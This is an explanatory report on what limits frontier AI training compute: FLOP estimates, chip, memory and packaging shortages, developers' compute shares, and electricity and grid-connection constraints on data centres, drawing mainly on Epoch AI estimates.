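# Computing limits on frontier AI training and how developers have worked around them

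## What a frontier training run needs

Frontier AI models are the most advanced general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They are usually compared by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that maintains the largest public database of AI models, defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

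Training compute has grown by a factor of thousands since 2020. At various times since 2023, shortages of chips, electricity, suitable sites, fast memory and money have each limited what developers could build. Much of the engineering in recent models is easier to understand as a response to whichever of these was scarcest at the time.

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. The total for a frontier training run has 26 or 27 digits, so people write it in powers of ten. For example, 1e26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Chip speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second, and is easy to confuse with the total.

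### Stages, parameters and the factor of six

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model reads text and other data and predicts each next token. A token is the unit of text a model handles, about three quarters of an English word. After each batch of data, the training software adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made the predictions slightly better. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as solving a maths problem or fixing a software bug. A checker scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. Inference means running a model to produce output. It happens whenever a user sends a prompt, and also during RL, because the model has to write out each attempt.

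A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, or sparse model, divides much of the network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, which gives better quality for the same compute. All of a sparse model's parameters have to fit in memory, but only some, called the active parameters, are used for any one token. "8x sparsity" means the model has eight times as many total parameters as active ones.

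Only the active ones matter for the compute bill. For each token, an active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. That is the forward pass, and inference needs nothing more. Training adds a backward pass to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the software must compute one set of corrections for the parameters and another to hand back to the layer before. Two plus four is six:

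training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the database, gives the same rule and counts repeated passes over the data as extra tokens. Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is about 3.8e25 FLOP. The rule leaves out some of the work of relating distant tokens in long texts, and it does not cover the attempts that a model writes during RL.

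### How big a model, on how much text

For a fixed compute budget, the formula determines the product of parameters and tokens but not the split between them. A model that is too large sees too little text to set its parameters well, while one that is too small lacks the capacity to absorb all the text it sees. The "compute-optimal" split lies between these extremes, where prediction error is lowest. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes to find it, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with about as much compute as their earlier model Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), and Chinchilla performed clearly better.

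The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is not always 20. Meta estimated from its experiments for Llama 3.1 that the best ratio was near 40 at that model's scale. Experiments on sparse models from January 2025 suggest that the best ratio at 8x sparsity is roughly three times that of a dense model. Public estimates of the best ratio above 1e26 FLOP are extrapolations.

Developers also have a reason to depart from the optimum deliberately, because it ignores the compute needed to serve the model after training. Inference takes two FLOP per active parameter per token and training takes six, so once users have generated three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, serving it has taken as much compute as pretraining did. A company that expects heavy use may therefore prefer a smaller model trained on more text than the optimum calls for, which performs slightly worse for the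 same training budget but is cheaper to run.

### One run, worked through

Take 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip behind most of the training compute in Epoch's database as of 2025. Each can do about 2e15 operations per second in FP8, a format that stores every number in 8 bits. Real runs fall well short of that peak, because chips wait for memory and for each other. Assume 40% utilisation and 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds:

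100,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 ≈ 6e26 FLOP

The 40% is the least certain number here. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs, which would put the total between 4.7e26 and 7.8e26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 falls within that range. Epoch AI reports in a 2024 analysis of the limits to scaling that Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. Meta used a 16-bit format, in which an H100 peaks at half its FP8 speed. At that peak, the model's 3.8e25 FLOP works out to 38% of what the cluster could have done. It is less clear whether developers do as well in FP8 on clusters six times the size. Epoch's estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, imply about 28% of the FP8 peak.

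An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Processors, switches and the rest of the server roughly double that, to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so the computing equipment needs some 140–150 megawatts (MW). Cooling and losses in power conversion bring the whole site to around 170 MW.

The run takes 216 million chip-hours, which would cost between $410 million and $475 million at the rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4. Grok 4 is a close match for this hypothetical run. Epoch estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, but warns that the xAI statements behind these estimates are often vague.

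What could a developer train with 6e26 FLOP? It depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters.

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (dense, the 2022 rule) | 2.2 trillion | 45 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| 40 (dense, as for Llama 3.1) | 1.6 trillion | 63 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| 120 (8x sparsity) | 0.9 trillion | 110 trillion | 7.3 trillion |

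Compute rises with the square of model size here because a bigger model also needs more text, so ten times the compute trains a model only about three times larger. The sparse option needs seven times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

### Separate ceilings

A training run needs all these inputs at once, in fairly fixed proportions, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. If the developer owns the 100,000 H100s but its site has only 100 MW for computing equipment, it can run about 67,000 of them at 1.5 kilowatts apiece. The three-month total drops to 4e26 FLOP, and buying more chips would not raise it. If the utility then triples the supply, the site can power 200,000 chips, but the developer has only 100,000, so the total returns to 6e26 FLOP and chips replace electricity as the limit.

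Getting past that limit takes money. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that in August a data centre in Memphis, with chips owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, held the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, drew 946 MW for computing and had cost $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent including buildings and equipment. At that price another 100,000 would cost $3.2 billion, so the limit becomes how much investors will provide.

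The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, which is far easier when they are close together, so the power available at a single site matters as well as the total. A developer with 500 MW spread over ten sites may have no single site that can host a 150 MW run.

Memory limits which models are practical to run more than it limits how much compute a developer can spend. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the chip that holds the model while it runs. A standard server has eight H100s, for a total of 640 gigabytes. The sparse model in the table has 7.3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they fill 3.7 terabytes, or nearly six servers, before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. The training budget is large enough to train this model, but serving it quickly on those machines would be difficult.

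A developer short of chips can also train for longer, and many have. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a long run ties up hardware while competitors find better methods, and in 2024 Epoch thought it unlikely that any run would last more than a year.

The limits also rise at different speeds. According to Epoch, a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and developers who want new power stations have to plan three to five years ahead. New chips ease several limits at once. For example, Colossus 2, which uses newer Nvidia chips, needs about 850 watts for computing per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,400 for actual H100s. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch estimated the largest training run possible under each of four limits (power, chips, data and communication delays) and took the lowest estimate, which was the one for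 power.

The spending limit is the hardest to see from outside because the final run is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI uses "training compute" for the final run alone, excluding the experiments around it, and put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute at about $9 billion for 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, as saying that experiments come first because a company wants to know that its method works before it commits to a long pretraining run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. The hypothetical run above would have cost less than 5% of that.

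### Growth since 2020 and the largest known run

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x). That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000x. More chips, longer runs and better chips all contributed, but most of the growth came from higher spending, with training costs rising 3.5x a year. Epoch AI does not adjust for numerical precision, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on the same chips can double the recorded FLOP.

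The highest figure in the database as of late November 2026 belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch's numbers, gives it as about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4e26 FLOP. This is an estimate, as are most of the landmarks on the way there:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Estimate from second-hand reports of hardware and duration |
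| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Calculated from parameters and tokens that Meta disclosed |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | Estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | Estimate from xAI's public statements |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4e26 | Estimate |

Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* describes the three grades Epoch AI gives its estimates of training compute. A "confident" estimate should have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true figure, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. When a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

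Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch put above 1e26 FLOP. In the 19 months from its release to GPT-6 Astra's, the record in the table only doubled, while growth of 5x a year would have multiplied it by 13. The largest runs may have stopped growing so fast, or the table may be missing some of them. About half of Epoch's notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. The top seven entries all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Given what Anthropic spends, it is more likely missing because nobody outside the company has a good estimate for its models than because its runs are too small.

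Hardware for much larger runs exists. At 40% utilisation in FP8, Colossus 2 as it stood in August could have done the estimated computation for GPT-6 Astra's training in about 12 days if one developer had used all of it. No developer had the whole site, because SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. A SpaceX share-offering document that Willison (2026) quoted in May says that SpaceXAI was then training Grok 5 there.

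## Chip supply: factories, memory and competing designs

TSMC of Taiwan made almost every AI chip in those data centres. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design the chips, and TSMC manufactures them, combining its own silicon with memory from three other suppliers. A shortage at any step delays the finished chip, and the main bottleneck has changed since 2023.

### From wafer to rack

Production starts with a 12-inch disc of silicon called a wafer. TSMC prints circuits onto it using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer yields dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its chip component data, TSMC has about 90% of world capacity for the most advanced wafers, which sell for roughly $17,500 to $20,000 each.

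SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of memory dies. TSMC joins memory and logic in a step called advanced packaging. Its method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

Server manufacturers then build the packaged chips into racks, along with processors, network switches, power supplies and cooling. Epoch's component data stop at the chip, so much less public evidence exists on shortages at this last stage. Network switches may be in short supply. On Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, covered in Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, a J.P. Morgan analyst said they had heard that the company's newest switch chip was almost sold out for the following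 year.

Epoch assumes that a chip sells about 10 weeks after its logic wafer leaves the factory and about eight weeks after packaging begins. Installation adds more time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first revenue, a delay that had shrunk to weeks by the end of the year. A finished wafer therefore takes roughly three to five months to become a working chip, even when nothing is scarce.

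### The scarcest step

Packaging was the first clear bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates it to late 2024 and early 2025. The component data begin in 2024, so the evidence for a bottleneck in 2023 is thinner, but TSMC could package only 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month that year, about a fifth of its capacity two years later.

Epoch AI compared world output of each component with the amount that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD consumed. In late 2024 and early 2025, these four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output but only about 11% of advanced logic wafers. Most of the other logic wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so an AI chip designer short of logic could outbid a phone maker. Packaging had almost no other buyers, so making more AI chips required more packaging capacity. TSMC raised that capacity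 to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and the four designers' share fell to 80–85%. Epoch had earlier estimated their share at above 90% for 2025 as a whole, so the shortage may have eased only modestly.

Memory became the tightest constraint on chip supply during 2025. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as the earlier H200, and Google's new chips also needed more. By the second half of the year, the four designers were taking nearly all of the world's HBM. That share is weak evidence of a shortage on its own, because HBM has few uses outside AI and new US export controls had just shut out China, a major buyer, which would have raised their share even in a glut.

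The behavior of buyers and sellers is more convincing evidence of a shortage. All three manufacturers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its lithography machines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) includes a remark by a Micron executive, who called it the worst mismatch of supply and demand in 25 years in the industry.

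The shortage continued into 2026, and in May Epoch AI expected it to last through 2027. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and co-founder of Epoch AI, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that memory makers want to expand but lack clean-room space, and that the few companies able to build the factories are fully booked. He expected phones to cost more because they compete for the same memory production.

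The packaging shortage has eased further. TrendForce, a market research firm cited in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, projected that the CoWoS shortfall would narrow from about 20% of demand early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. The supply of logic chips, however, is tightening. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and AI chips will take a larger share of the most advanced wafers. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Its customers wanted more, but Heim pointed out that a factory running well below capacity could ruin the company, so it will not build based on an AI developer's forecast alone.

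The shortage has also raised costs. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with HBM accounting for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory rose from 52% of an AI chip's component cost at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, partly because of scarcity and partly because chips used larger memories and newer types of HBM. Developers mostly rent chips, and the hourly price rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

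### How fast supply grows

Epoch AI measures world capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. One of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as 2.3. The measure suits training better than inference, where memory often matters more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers delivered chips, some of which are not yet installed in a data centre.

By the end of 2025, the large chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, triple the figure a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, when H100 sales took off, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch also publishes a figure of 3.3x a year (90% confidence interval 2.7x to 4.1x), which it describes as growth in total available capacity. But Epoch fitted that trend to quarterly sales since 2022, so it also measures growth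 in quarterly sales, and it is higher because it includes the surge of 2023.

The stock figure implies that about 13 million H100-equivalents were added in 2025 to an existing 7 million. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add 33 million and bring the stock to about 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. The stock tripled in 2025, and its annual growth will keep slowing towards 2.5x if sales continue to grow at that rate. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin, its next generation, by the end of its July quarter.

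The computing power of Google's new chips, called TPUs, has grown quickly in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps design the chips and supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together they equal 2 million H100s in computing power, double the previous quarter's total and more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch's data from January 2026 show about 780,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, equivalent to only 0.8 million H100s, so almost all the growth over the year came from more powerful chips.

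### Chips other than Nvidia's

Nvidia designed about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and supplied over 66% of the computing capacity. The approximate prices in the table, from Epoch AI, show why Nvidia's largest customers would rather design their own chips.

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
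| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,600 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v7 | $13,000 | 2.3 | $5,600 |

The comparison makes the in-house chips look somewhat cheaper than they are. Google's and Amazon's prices are what they pay their suppliers, which excludes their own design costs, and an outside customer pays more. None of the prices include servers or buildings. Still, the gap is large, and most of it is probably Nvidia's profit margin. Components for all the chips sold in 2025 cost about $4,000 per H100-equivalent ($52 billion divided by 13 million).

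The same arithmetic helps explain why AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory. Doubling the price of HBM would add roughly $2,500 per H100-equivalent, which is about a sixth of the price for a B200 and more than two fifths for a TPU. A buyer desperate for capacity would probably pay the increase on a B200.

Google's programme is the most mature. Its TPU v7, also known as Ironwood, matches Nvidia's B200 in 8-bit speed and has the same 192 gigabytes of memory, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. Nvidia's chip has faster links to neighbouring chips and supports 4-bit arithmetic, while Google can connect 9,216 of its chips into a single system. Production of the next generation has begun. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described the new TPU 8i as at least comparable to Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, though Broadcom has a commercial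 interest in the chip. Google has also taken on a second design partner, MediaTek, whose large-scale production is running about a year late, according to Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027*.

Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and much of that capacity serves Anthropic. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in the quarter it reported in September 2026, and deliveries of Meta's own designs are also increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

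Designing its own chip lets a company avoid Nvidia's queue and prices, but it does little to ease the shortage, because TPUs and Trainium chips need TSMC's wafers and packaging and the same HBM as other chips. Nvidia has secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, which Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* puts at roughly half the year's output, assuming TSMC reaches 140,000 wafers a month by December. Under Epoch's lower range of 90,000 to 110,000, Nvidia's share would be nearer two thirds. An in-house chip adds to world computing supply only if it gets more computation from each unit of a scarce component. TPU v7 does this to a degree, using 82 gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent where the B300 uses 114. The B300's extra memory is an advantage for serving large models, so the difference partly reflects what each chip is meant to do.

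Broadcom has told investors that it has secured enough supply to double its AI chip revenue to about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year. If HBM stays sold out through 2027, some of that supply will be memory that would otherwise have gone to other chip designers.

### Several suppliers, including rivals

Anthropic has spread its purchases more widely than any other leading developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured in power, was Trainium2, and the rest was a mix of TPUs and Nvidia chips. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips. Engineers must spend significant time maintaining software for each kind of chip, but using three kinds lets Anthropic draw on three separate allocations of TSMC's output.

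Anthropic's largest chip commitments are to Google's TPUs. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that Anthropic has committed to more than a million, buying around 400,000 and renting 600,000 or more through Google's cloud business. If all of them are as fast as TPU v7, a million chips would equal 2.3 million H100s, about twice the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts more TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Google sells Anthropic this hardware while also competing with it in AI models. Just over half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models.

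OpenAI once relied mainly on Microsoft for compute but has added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as suppliers. Even Meta, which owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute, signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025.

Developers who need capacity at short notice pay more for it. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid around $1.95 on average in 2024, partly because longer contracts earn discounts. In 2026, however, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, the older xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its entire cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion.

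At $2 an hour, $15 billion would rent about 860,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Anthropic is paying more than that rate unless its part of Colossus 2 holds more than half a million of them, and Epoch AI suspects a large premium. But these chips were already installed and running, while new ones would have had to go through the whole supply chain, starting with memory that manufacturers had already sold to other customers.

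### Who uses the world's AI compute

Deals like this move existing capacity from one user to another, and a lot of capacity could still be moved. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave an estimate for each of five developers. The last column of the table assumes that chips take one quarter to install, which would put the working total at 16 million H100-equivalents.

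| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

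The five together account for about 38%. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were working, and the five had roughly half of them. The rest runs advertising and video recommendations, smaller developers' models and open-weight models, among other uses. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but much of it does this other work or, in Google's case, serves cloud customers.

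The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and a separate estimate from its reported cloud spending gives almost the same result (1.64 million). Anthropic's figure rests largely on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor is not an ideal source, and the memo is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's spending, which was only 42% of OpenAI's that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. The figures for Google and Meta are uncertain because it is unclear how each company divides its chips internally.

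### When a growing share runs out

The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch's estimates show Anthropic's compute growing almost sixfold in 2025, though the figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 come from different methods. By comparison, the world's total compute tripled.

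A share that starts at *s* changes each year by the ratio of the two growth rates:

share after *t* years = *s* × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)^*t*

Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and grow theirs 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. Their share would rise by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. The table shows when their calculated share would reach 100%, counting from the end of 2025, and adds a case where the world total grows 2.5x a year, the recent rate for chip sales.

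| Developers growing 4x a year | World grows 3x a year | World grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, from 20% | 5.6 years (2031) | 3.4 years (2029) |
| All five developers, from 38% | 3.4 years (2029) | 2.1 years (early 2028) |

World growth is probably somewhere between the values in the columns. The second row is more speculative than the first, because nobody has good evidence that all five are growing at 4x. The table mainly shows how sensitive the end date is. Slowing world growth from 3x to 2.5x brings it forward by more than two years for OpenAI and Anthropic.

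The developers would have to slow down well before their share of AI compute reached 100%. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, where American developers are unlikely to get it. Long contracts tie up much of the rest, and Google and Meta will not readily switch off the recommendation systems that earn their advertising revenue. As the developers' share rises, each further percentage point has to come from someone with a better reason to keep it, so prices would probably rise before the developers slowed down.

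Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total, at 2.5x or 3x a year instead of 4x. Epoch estimates that sustaining 4x would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even after allowing for better chips. The largest cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year, and total spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch thinks spending could feasibly double every year from there only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

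## Electricity and data centre sites

If chip sales grow as fast in 2026 as they have since 2024, buyers will have to find buildings and electricity for about 33 million more H100-equivalents. A finished chip can reach its buyer within months, but a new grid connection often takes years. Since August 2026, several American states and counties have also stopped approving new data centre sites or plan to stop.

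### From chips to megawatts

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts (GW) across eight buildings, according to Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), a Chinese article about what would happen if America could not build data centres. Epoch AI expects the finished site to hold the equivalent of a million H100s, or about 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if each counts as 2.5 H100s.

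A Blackwell chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so the chips alone need 480 MW. A full rack of 72 chips draws around 130 kilowatts because it also contains processors, network links and power supplies, so 5,600 racks draw about 730 MW. Switches between the racks, storage and management servers bring the computing equipment to a little over 800 MW. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and on the hottest days, cooling equipment and losses in power conversion take up the rest of the 1.2 GW.

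The chips therefore account for 40% of the site's peak power, the same share that Epoch AI gives for large AI data centres in general. The match does not independently confirm the figure, because Epoch works out most sites' chip counts from their power capacity. At a 40% share, a site's peak power can be estimated by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 2.5. Epoch used this multiplier to estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly New York State's peak demand.

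The Abilene site needs 1.2 kW of power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, another 33 million H100-equivalents would need about 40 GW, so the industry would have to add more capacity in one year than it had built in total by the end of 2025.

Published power figures for data centre sites use two different measures. The 1.2 GW figure for Abilene covers the whole site, while the 946 MW reported for Colossus 2 in Memphis covers only the computing equipment.

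According to S&P Global, Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, about twice as much as Blackwell, so a building with a fixed power supply can hold only about half as many chips. Each Rubin chip does far more work. Nvidia claims ten times the performance per watt, but that is a vendor's figure and a much larger gain than the long-run trend.

### Power per training run

In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, published a forecast of how much power the largest training runs will need. Power per run had grown 2.2x a year, and the largest runs had passed 100 MW. Training compute had grown much faster, at 4–5x a year, but two trends held power down. Leading AI chips did 40% more operations per watt each year (26% for a broader set of chips), and runs became 26–50% longer each year, which spread the same work over more time. The growth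 rates combine like this:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Mid-range values give 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.3x a year, close to the measured rate. Epoch and EPRI expected run length to grow only 10–20% a year from then on, because many runs already exceeded 100 days and developers do not want to wait longer for results. That changes the calculation to 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8x a year. They forecast growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year, which puts the largest run in 2030 at 4 to 16 GW.

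Epoch and EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply that much power. They also pointed out that a limit on run length might slow the growth of compute instead of increasing power demand. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so a run at the upper end of the forecast would probably need several sites.

The largest known run since then, GPT-6 Astra, falls below the trend. Its estimated computation would require about 136,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation for 100 days. Hardware as efficient as that in Colossus 2 would draw 115 MW to do this computing, or about 160 MW for the whole site. Growth of 2.2x a year from just over 100 MW in mid-2025 would have passed 220 MW by mid-2026. OpenAI may have used more power by training faster on more chips, since halving the duration doubles the power. The compute estimate is also uncertain.

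### Why a grid connection takes years

A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility or grid operator and joins its interconnection queue. Its engineers model whether the existing lines, substations and power stations could handle the extra load at the worst hour of the year, including with a major line out of service. If not, the engineers list the upgrades required and their cost. Each study assumes that everyone earlier in the queue will build, so when one applicant withdraws, the engineers may have to redo the studies for applicants behind it.

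Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with building a data centre, and developers often file several applications for a project they intend to build once. Texas is the extreme case. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, has an estimated 474 GW of connection requests in its queue (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever served, and data centres account for about 90% of the queue. Huxiu puts the number of projects at about 1,800 and considers most of them speculative. ERCOT had planned to study many of the requests together, in a review called Batch Zero, instead of one at a time.

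After approval, developers still have to wait for equipment and construction. The large transformers that connect a site to high-voltage lines are built to order in a small number of factories, and both they and switchgear (heavy-duty circuit breakers and related equipment) have backlogs of several years. New transmission lines can take a decade, mostly because they cross many owners' land and need permission along the whole route. If the region also lacks generating capacity, someone has to build a power station. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by the end of 2025 the biggest American one, GE Vernova, had sold nearly all its production through 2028.

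Some of these waits overlap, but the site can't open until the longest one ends. Construction takes about two years for a gigawatt site and is rarely the longest wait.

America as a whole is less short of electricity than the queues suggest. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough to run its data centres and that the problem is getting it to them. Utilities size their systems for a few very hot or very cold hours, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, takes a similar view. It recommends linking the costs that grid operators may recover to how much they shorten their studies, which makes sense only if slow procedure causes much of the delay.

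### Ways round the queue

The quickest way around a limited grid supply is to generate electricity on site. In 2024, xAI built Colossus 1 in a former factory in Memphis and powered it with truck-mounted gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough electricity. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that the site had reached 280 MW by mid-2025 and still relied on mobile generators.

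The turbines xAI installed reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby districts after the installation. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, ten months after Colossus 1 opened.

Small turbines are easier to buy than the large ones in power stations, but they burn more fuel per unit of electricity. On-site generation also needs a gas pipeline, which requires its own permits. Huxiu reports that in March 2026 New Mexico's land office refused a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a planned 2.45 GW OpenAI site.

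Fuel cells avoid the turbine backlog. They convert gas to electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, and emit much less nitrogen dioxide. American Electric Power, a large utility, agreed in 2024 to buy up to 1 GW of fuel cells for data centres from Bloom Energy, the main American supplier. In July 2025, Bloom promised Oracle that it could power a whole data centre within 90 days. Fuel cells cost more than turbines, and few sites had used them at close to gigawatt scale.

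Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop calculating together, so a site's power demand can swing by tens of megawatts within seconds. These swings can damage generators and disturb the grid. xAI installed about 150 MW of Tesla batteries in Memphis to absorb them and to cover short interruptions. Batteries run down after a few hours, so they can power a site through an evening peak but cannot replace its power supply.

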